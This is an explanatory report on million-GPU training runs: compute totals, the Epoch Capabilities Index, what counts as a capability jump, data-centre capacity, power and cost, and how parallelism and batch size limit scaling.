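# Million-GPU training runs and the question of a sudden jump in AI capability

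## Training runs, computing power and what counts as a jump

A training run turns a blank AI model into a working one. Thousands of chips run together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a single model until its output is good. AI companies have made their largest runs bigger year after year because bigger runs have so far produced better models. They are now finishing sites that hold about a million AI chips.

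Some people expect a single training run on a million GPUs to produce a model that is suddenly and decisively more capable than its predecessors. Others expect one more step on a trend that has held through earlier increases in scale. A third view is that much of the coming progress may come from many smaller systems working together, in which case the size of the largest run matters less. Part of the disagreement arises because "jump" can mean at least three different events.

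### What the chips do

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The input text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model combines the tokens with its parameters through layers of multiplication and addition, then produces a probability for every token that could come next.

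Training repeats one cycle, hundreds of thousands of times or more in a large run. The chips pass a batch of text through the model and compare its predicted probabilities for each next token with the token that actually followed. They then work backwards through the layers to find which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjust each parameter slightly in that direction. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, which suits a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does thousands of multiplications at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video games, and the same capacity for parallel arithmetic made them the standard chip for AI.

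Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly

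$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. FLOP is a convenient unit because it doesn't depend on the hardware. A hundred thousand chips running for ten months do the same amount of computation as a million chips running for one month, if they work equally well. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, measures a chip's speed. Neither unit measures quality, so two runs of equal size can produce quite different models if one team had better data or methods.

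A model uses computing power, or compute, at three stages: pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, which usually takes the most compute, the model learns to predict text and other data. In RL, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute in this stage goes into producing the attempts. Inference, or running the finished model, changes no parameters and takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. The model in the example would have to write around 30 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training.

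A model can give better answers if it writes out long intermediate reasoning during inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this and other techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more compute for the initial training continues to help. The owner of a million chips therefore has options other than using them all to pretrain one model.

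The best-studied link between compute and results is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to a series of smaller runs and use to predict the loss of a larger one. Loss is the model's average error in guessing the next token. Some of that error is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the rest, as long as model size and data grow together. If one tenfold increase removes a quarter of the reducible loss, the next removes a quarter of what is left, so the predicted loss falls gradually, with smaller gains from each increase. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the formula doesn't predict how well a model with a given loss can write a working program or find a security flaw, so researchers need tests to compare abilities.

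### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored from 0% to 100%. According to *Interpreting ECI*, Epoch AI's guide to its Epoch Capabilities Index, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which every good model scores near the top. Models from three years ago score zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, so no single benchmark can trace a long trend.

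*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by linking benchmarks together, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch keeps updating. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer one is. A chain of such overlaps puts models on one scale even when they have no benchmark in common.

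The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the capability of the model, $D$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, and very different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35.

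A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best match all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time, including a jump, comes from the scores and isn't an assumption of the method.

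The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores all other models relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete.

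Epoch estimates model scores and benchmark difficulty jointly, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. If a strong new model does badly on a benchmark that had looked easy, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, and every model with a good score on it gains a little, even if nobody has retested that model. New benchmarks are a likely source of such changes. As Ho and colleagues point out, few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve and the fit probably overestimates the difficulty. Epoch has also replaced the frequentist fitting method mentioned in its *Domain-specific ECI* with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each score.

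The shifts are small. OpenAI's o3-pro fell from 148.75 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 147.51 in the data of 1 September 2026, while the small model GPT-5 nano rose from 138.81 in an older fit to 141.11. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. GPT-5 nano therefore gained the equivalent of about two months of frontier progress without any change to the model. Comparing a score from a new fit with a trend line from an old one can create the appearance of a small jump or hide a real one.

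A single number also hides a model's uneven strengths, as Ho and colleagues concede. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. More recent scores are also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. The index is still the best single measure of whether a model is ahead of the trend, though refitting alone introduces an error of perhaps a couple of months either way.

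### Three meanings of a jump

Sometimes people use "jump" to mean a change in one ability, where a model fails at a task nearly every time and a somewhat larger model built the same way mostly succeeds. Researchers call this an emergent ability, and they disagree about how often it really occurs. The definition compares models of different sizes, so a fast rise over calendar time is weak evidence for an emergent ability. If general capability rose by a steady 14 points a year, the best model's expected score would climb from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. The rise on ARC-AGI would look abrupt in the news despite the steady rise in general capability.

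Forecasters more often mean a jump by the whole model, in which a new release scores far above the trend line through earlier ones. This is a jump in the strict sense, and it is best measured in months of progress at the earlier rate. A model 14 points above the line is a year ahead of the trend. Models always scatter somewhat around a trend, so a small lead means little. Epoch's projection for early December 2026 is 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model of 165.2 to 175.0. A model would have to beat the projection by more than six points, or about five months of progress, before ordinary scatter became an unlikely explanation. If each release gains more than releases used to, the trend has steepened and progress has accelerated, but this can happen without a jump by any single model.

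The word "jump" can also refer to a large change in consequences, which may follow from a modest gain in capability if that gain takes a model past some threshold. For example, the model might become reliable enough to do a task without supervision, or make an attack possible that was not possible before.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A company releases a model every six months, and the trend predicts a gain of 7 points for the next one. That release could go three ways.

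- The model gains 7 points. Between it and a test version with slightly less training compute, success at solving one obscure kind of cipher went from 2% to 85%. Nobody has a use for the cipher. An ability has emerged, while the trend and the world outside are as they were.
- The company spends fifty times more compute and the model gains 21 points, which puts it a year ahead of schedule. Engineers also trained a dozen sizes in between, and every skill improved gradually from each size to the next. Customers get better answers and go on working as before. This is a jump against the trend with no emergent ability and no threshold.
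- The model gains 7 points, and its accuracy at checking insurance claims creeps from 98.7% to 99.1%, in line with forecasts. The regulator allows insurers to drop the human check at 99%, and they do so within months. The consequences are large, although no ability appeared from nowhere and the model is exactly on trend.

Something like the insurance case may already have happened in cybersecurity. Lee's score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra is close to Epoch's projection of 165 to 166 for September 2026. Yet in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws unknown to the software's makers. The case isn't clear-cut, because OpenAI also called the gain in cyber capabilities "a significant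 jump", and an average over many benchmarks can stay on trend while one component rises sharply.

A model can also achieve a record score and still fall short of a practical threshold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

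## How much computation a million GPUs can supply

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

A chip's peak speed is the amount of arithmetic it could do each second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

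The GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a peak speed of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second per GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. A million of them working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would supply

$$10^{6} \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A hundred days is a realistic length for a training run. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). The 40% utilisation is more optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining when they estimated the costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Those companies' H800 chips have slower memory and links than the H100, so a Blackwell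 cluster may well do better. Denain and Wu assumed much lower utilisation for RL, because producing attempts keeps the chips less busy. If half of the 100 days went to RL at 10% utilisation, the million GPUs would supply $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP instead of $8.6 \times 10^{27}$.

Lower precision raises the total. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and the GB200's peak doubles to about $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At the same utilisation, the run would reach $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, which increases rounding error. Engineers therefore keep the sensitive parts of the calculation in higher precision and gain somewhat less than a factor of two. Among the models in Denain and Wu's sample, only MiniMax-M2 was trained in 8-bit arithmetic.

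The table compares these totals with outside estimates for earlier models.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 |
| Largest models of early 2026 | about 10²⁷ | 50 |
| A million GB200s, 100 days, 16-bit | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 430 |
| A million GB200s, 100 days, 8-bit | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 860 |

A training run on a million GB200s would use about nine times as much computation as the latest models, a more relevant comparison than the factor of 430 over GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of four to five a year, with the caveat that data on closed models are thin after early 2025. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes 16 to 19 months. Counting from early 2026, the trend would reach a run of this size around the middle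 of 2027 or a little later.

An older projection gives a similar date. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extended the trend in training runs and projected that the largest run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the projected run would use about a million GB200s. A developer who completed such a run in late 2027 would be keeping pace with the trend in compute, and only a substantially earlier or much larger run would break it.

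### Power and cost

Nvidia's standard GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, so a million GPUs fill nearly 13,900 racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,833 watts of server power per GPU, or about 132 kilowatts per full rack. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, which brings the total for a million GPUs to 2.1 gigawatts. This is the site's IT power, which most comparisons of data centres use. For cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds 20% for the biggest cloud companies and 40% for other owners, which brings the whole facility to between 2.5 and 2.9 gigawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

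A million GB200s running for 100 days supply about 6.1 billion H100-equivalent hours. Renting that much computation at $2 an hour would cost roughly $12 billion, and the range of $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu used gives $9 billion to $18 billion. The price could be lower because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar, or higher because GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

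For comparison, OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $13.7 billion in an average 100 days. A million-GPU run at $2 per GPU-hour would use nearly all of that for as long as it lasted, leaving very little for serving customers or other research.

### The largest sites in late 2026

No single site yet has the computing capacity of a million GB200s. The table shows the five largest sites by Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity. The last column gives the number of GB200s with the same peak speed, which is the number of H100-equivalents divided by 2.53.

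| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power | Same speed in GB200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 583,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 403,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 323,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 304,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 304,000 |

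How much computation a million chips can supply depends heavily on the chip. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed. If nearly all its chips are still Trainium2s, the site already has around 1.2 million of them, but little more than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. Musk's numbers are much higher than the outside estimate. In late September 2026 he counted 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 of the slightly newer GB300s in operation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He announced three more batches of 220,000 GPUs each, due within days, at the end of November and at the end of December, which would bring the total to 1.21 million.

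The September count of 550,000 GPUs is plausible. It comes to about 1.39 million H100-equivalents, slightly below the 1.475 million in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page last updated on 27 November. The schedule is harder to believe. The first two extra batches would bring the site to 990,000 GPUs, which would need about 2.2 gigawatts of IT power, 1.75 times the current estimate. Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the estimate could have missed one extra batch but probably not two. The site's projected final capacity, 1,531 megawatts in 2027, is also too small for 1.21 million GPUs, which would need about 2.7 gigawatts. Unless the projection is badly out of date, Musk's million GPUs will arrive late or include some housed elsewhere.

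Delays are common at this scale. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by 1 October, but the current estimate is 770,000. The site is already in productive use, though. In October, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presented the site's first phase as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models. Abilene kept closer to its timetable and has roughly doubled since May.

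Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site is due to have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, enough for a million GB200s. Newer chips should need less power for the same computation. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is projected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1,632 megawatts in 2028, which is nearly twice as much computation per watt as a GB200 delivers.

The formula also gives a ceiling for what one existing site could do now. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for a single 100-day run, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would use about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, five times the estimate for the largest models of early 2026. Forecasters worry about a compute overhang, meaning capacity that companies have built but not yet used for training, because it would let somebody scale up by a large factor at once. The fivefold increase here is modest, because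 a run that started in December 2026 would finish in March 2027, about a year after those models, and training compute normally grows by a factor of four to five each year. The estimate of $10^{27}$ for those models could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the match is rough, but it doesn't suggest a large reserve of unused scale at any one site.

### How much of a site goes into one run

SpaceXAI is unlikely to do this, partly because a site on these lists may not be a single machine. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network connects them. Colossus 2 began in Memphis and has spread across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where two more data centres, Spam and Gun Range, are being added to it, according to *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

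For training, the useful figure is the size of the largest coherent cluster, a group of chips on one fast network that can work on a single job. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the largest in September 2025 was Colossus 1, with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. They exclude Google from this ranking because it trains across several data centres.

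SpaceXAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and the AI company Reflection, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A training run across the whole of Colossus 2 would cost SpaceXAI income of that order, on top of the power bill.

Known training runs are much smaller than the largest sites. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported in September that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300, and that another 400,000 were on the way. If the run used 100,000 GB200s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it performed about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, close to outside estimates for the largest models of early 2026. A run on a million GPUs would need ten times as many chips.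 Even if OpenAI put all 400,000 new chips into the same run as the first 100,000, it would be only halfway to a million.

AI companies also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents across all its sites at the end of 2025. A million GB200s would provide nearly one and a half times as much computing power as that fleet. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and running models for around a billion users.

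Most of the compute used for research and development doesn't go into training released models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on this compute with the cost of their final training runs, which produce the released models. The rest of the spending covers experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
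| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies had published their compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs by dividing each model's estimated FLOP by the chips' useful speed to get GPU-hours, then multiplying by a rental price. The results have wide error bars. A single video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's total. Without MiniMax's video models, the final runs' share of its spending drops to about 12%, in line with the others. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

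It is sensible to spend heavily on experiments before a large run, because a team that commits $12 billion to one run wants to know beforehand which data and methods work, and it can find out only by training many smaller models. As long as this is true, the largest run will use a fraction of a company's chips, and a company will need several million GPUs to use a million in one run.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the fleet needed for a million-GPU run. If half of its compute goes to research and just under a tenth of that to final runs, the final runs take about 5% of the yearly total. Doing them all within 100 days would take 17.5% of the fleet during that time. For the fleet of late 2025, that is about 120,000 GB200s, close to the number reported for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the share comes from 2024 and covers more than one model. At the same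 share, a run on a million GB200s would need a fleet of more than 14 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI, and 12 gigawatts of GB200s would supply about that much computing power. This estimate, too, suggests that such a run will be possible around the end of 2027. A company could do it sooner by giving one run a larger share of its fleet, which would leave less for experiments and customers.

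### How long a run can last

A developer with fewer chips could try to compensate by training for longer. But Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because algorithms and hardware keep improving during the run, and a competitor who starts later can use the improved versions.

A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer has to finish on a fixed date and can choose only when to start. A run of $L$ years collects computation in proportion to $L$. Starting earlier, however, means settling for older methods and chips. If progress makes each dollar of training more productive at a continuous rate $r$ per year, a start $L$ years before the deadline costs a factor of $e^{-rL}$. The useful training is then proportional to

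$$L\,e^{-rL},$$

which is largest at $L = 1/r$. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together that is a factor of 4.05 a year, so $r = \ln 4.05 \approx 1.40$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

In this model, an 18-month run would do no better than a 100-day run that finished on the same date. The optimal run, at 8.6 months, delivers about 1.4 times the useful training of a 100-day run but occupies the chips 2.6 times as long. Nine months on a million GB200s would supply $2.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, but a company with other uses for its chips has good reason to stop well before then.

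The limit on run length is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumes that a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with, which is only partly true, since engineers can add newly bought chips midway. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best length in the simple model would fall to under six months.

Longer runs have been an important source of growth in training compute. The training time of leading language models has increased by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend it reaches the limit on run length around May 2027, with a plausible range from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.6 times a year, in line with the observed growth in training compute of four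 to five times a year. The match is loose, since no known run fills a whole site. Once runs stop getting longer, growth from bigger sites alone would be about 3.3 times a year. To keep up the old pace, developers would have to give each run a larger share of a site or spread it across several.

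## Splitting one training run across a million GPUs

A run on a million GPUs has to end with one model, so all the chips must work on the same set of parameters. In 100 days, a million GB200s can supply about enough computation to train a model with 8.5 trillion parameters on 170 trillion tokens, if the model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 17 terabytes, while a GB200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of memory. Engineers therefore have to split the model as well as the data.

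### Four ways to divide the work

Large runs combine several of the four methods that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

In data parallelism, engineers make many copies of the model and give each copy a different part of the batch. Each copy computes its own gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The copies then average their gradients once per update. The network traffic from this averaging depends on the number of parameters, not on the number of tokens in the batch.

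Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer. Each GPU holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes a partial result, and the GPUs must add up their partial results before the calculation can continue. In a standard language model, they do this four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The amount of data they exchange grows with the number of tokens.

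Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. Each stage passes its activations, the intermediate numbers for each token, to the next stage. This needs little bandwidth, but stages stand idle while the line fills and empties. If there are $p$ stages and engineers cut the work into $m$ pieces, called microbatches, the idle share is

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}.$$

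With 16 pipeline stages, the GPUs are idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% of the time with 64. A newer schedule can eliminate this idle time by doing some of the backward work during the gaps, as long as there are at least $2p-1$ microbatches for $p$ stages.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so a token's activations may have to be sent to another GPU at each of these layers.

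A hypothetical layout shows how much the traffic differs. Suppose the example model has 256 layers and each token's activations consist of about 53,000 numbers. Engineers split every layer across 64 GPUs in one rack and divide the layers among 16 racks. One copy of the model then uses 1,024 GPUs, and 1,024 copies use slightly more than a million. With 64 million tokens per batch, each copy handles 62,500 tokens per update.

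| Method | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Data received per GPU per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 33 GB |
| Tensor | Partial results | Four times per layer, for every microbatch | 850 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | At each boundary between stages | 0.2 GB |
| Expert | Activations | At each expert layer | None in a dense model |

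The tensor traffic has to stay inside the rack. Nvidia's NVLink, which connects GPUs within a rack, could carry 850 gigabytes in under a second. The network between racks, at 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, would take more than eight seconds.

### One update from start to finish

In this layout, an update goes as follows.

1. Each copy of the model gets 62,500 tokens, which the software cuts into 32 microbatches of about 2,000.
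2. The first microbatch enters the rack that holds layers 1 to 16. In each layer, the 64 GPUs multiply the activations by their own slices of the parameters and add up the partial results. The rack then passes the activations to the next rack and starts on the second microbatch.
3. The last rack turns the activations into predictions and computes the error.
4. The calculation runs backwards through the racks. Each GPU works out the gradient for its own 8.3 billion parameters and adds it to a running total over all 32 microbatches.
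5. Every GPU has a counterpart in each of the other 1,023 copies that holds the same slice. These counterparts average their totals in an operation called an all-reduce. Afterwards each has a gradient based on all 64 million tokens.
6. The optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the parameters, adjusts every slice. All copies are identical again, and the next update can begin.

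Step 5 can overlap with step 4, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the GPUs are still working on the earlier ones. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark at Extreme Scale* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes a benchmark on 8,192 GB200s in which each update of a 405-billion-parameter model took 1.27 seconds. The GPUs spent only about 0.02 seconds of that waiting for the network between racks. Going from 7,168 to 8,192 GPUs, with the same work per GPU, left the time per update almost unchanged. This is encouraging, but the range tested is narrow, and a million GPUs is 122 times as many as 8,192.

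Every copy of the model needs the merged gradient before it can continue, so a single slow link can delay them all, and this problem gets worse as the number of GPUs grows. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) describes a network protocol that Meta designed for clusters of up to a million GPUs. The protocol spreads each connection's packets over many paths and moves traffic away from congested or broken ones, so that a bad link slows only part of the transfer.

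### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so updates have to happen one after another. With 64 million tokens per batch, training on 170 trillion tokens takes 2.66 million updates, and the cluster must complete each one in about 3.2 seconds to finish in 100 days. With 16 million tokens per batch, there are 10.6 million updates and only 0.8 seconds for each.

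A smaller batch proportionally reduces the arithmetic per update, but the gradients stay the same size. Each GPU still has to receive 33 gigabytes, which takes about a third of a second at 100 gigabytes per second. That is a tenth of the arithmetic time for the larger batch and two-fifths for the smaller one. With the smaller batch, the transfer might still finish during the backward pass, which takes roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic time, or about half a second, but there would be little margin for a slow link. The microbatches would also shrink to about 500 tokens, so each GPU would have to fetch its parameters from its own memory four times as often per token.

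Larger batches avoid these problems and are the main way to use more chips. Their benefit is limited because the gradient from a batch only estimates the best direction in which to update the model for all text. More tokens make the estimate more precise, but eventually further precision hardly improves the step. Beyond this point, called the critical batch size, larger batches barely reduce the number of updates needed.

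A formula from 2018, which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested on modern language models, describes the trade-off. To reach a given loss with batch size $B$, a run needs $D$ tokens and $S$ updates:

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

Here $D_{\min}$ is the number of tokens needed with very small batches, and $S_{\min}$ the number of updates needed with enormous ones.

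| Batch size | Tokens needed | Updates needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of critical | 1.25 × minimum | 5 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Four times critical | 5 × minimum | 1.25 × minimum |

Suppose a company trains at the critical batch size, then quadruples both the number of chips and the batch size. Each update takes as long as before, and the number of updates needed to reach the same loss falls by only three-eighths. The run takes five-eighths as long but uses two and a half times as much computation.

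### How large a batch can be

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 3.3 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Model size made no clear difference. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports a very similar pattern from a different training set-up, so the result is less likely to be specific to one experiment.

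At 170 trillion tokens, the formula in *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of about 360 million tokens. A batch of 64 million tokens would need about 18% more training tokens than the minimum, and a batch of 16 million about 4% more. If this is right, a million GPUs can work on one model without much waste. But 170 trillion tokens is far more than any of the experiments used, so a small error in an exponent would produce a large error in the estimate.

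A related measure is the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. The 2018 formula implies that smaller batches always use data more efficiently, but in practice very small ones do slightly worse. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several published laws for the optimal batch size. At 170 trillion tokens, their results range from 18 million to 530 million. Schaipp's own law gives 76 million, close to the 64 million in the example.

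Part of the disagreement arises because such fits are sensitive to which runs are included. When Schaipp fitted a simple law directly to one set of runs, it predicted a batch size of about 96 million for the example. After he removed the runs with the most data for each model size, the same method predicted 29 million. Each update would take about 4.9 seconds at the larger batch size and 1.5 seconds at the smaller. The question is hard to settle because, as *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points out, the cost of the experiments has severely limited research on it.

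Large batches have worked in practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, was trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Developers usually start with small batches and enlarge them during training, because a model can learn from a rough gradient at first but needs more examples to reveal its remaining errors as it improves.

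Better optimizers may raise the limit further. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, also account for how the parameters in a grid relate to each other. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that both stayed stable and kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. The 100-million-token test used a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million. Muon averaged higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on maths (80.8 against 84.0).

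These runs used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, more than 100,000 times less than the million-GPU example. They also trained mixture-of-experts models, which may handle large batches better. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts per token, each expert processes only about 3% of the batch, or 2 million tokens out of 64 million. Only the parts that all tokens share process the full batch.

A batch of 64 million tokens looks reasonable for this run, and one several times larger may well work. A company with a million GPUs could test this beforehand by finding the best batch size for a smaller run, which would take comparatively little compute.

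### Limits on moving data

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month run could get before the chips spent too much time waiting for data. They built a simulator that searched for the fastest way to divide a model among the chips, given their speed, memory and network. For dense models on H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, their threshold for a serious decline, at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Companies could still do larger runs by adding chips, but each extra chip would contribute less.

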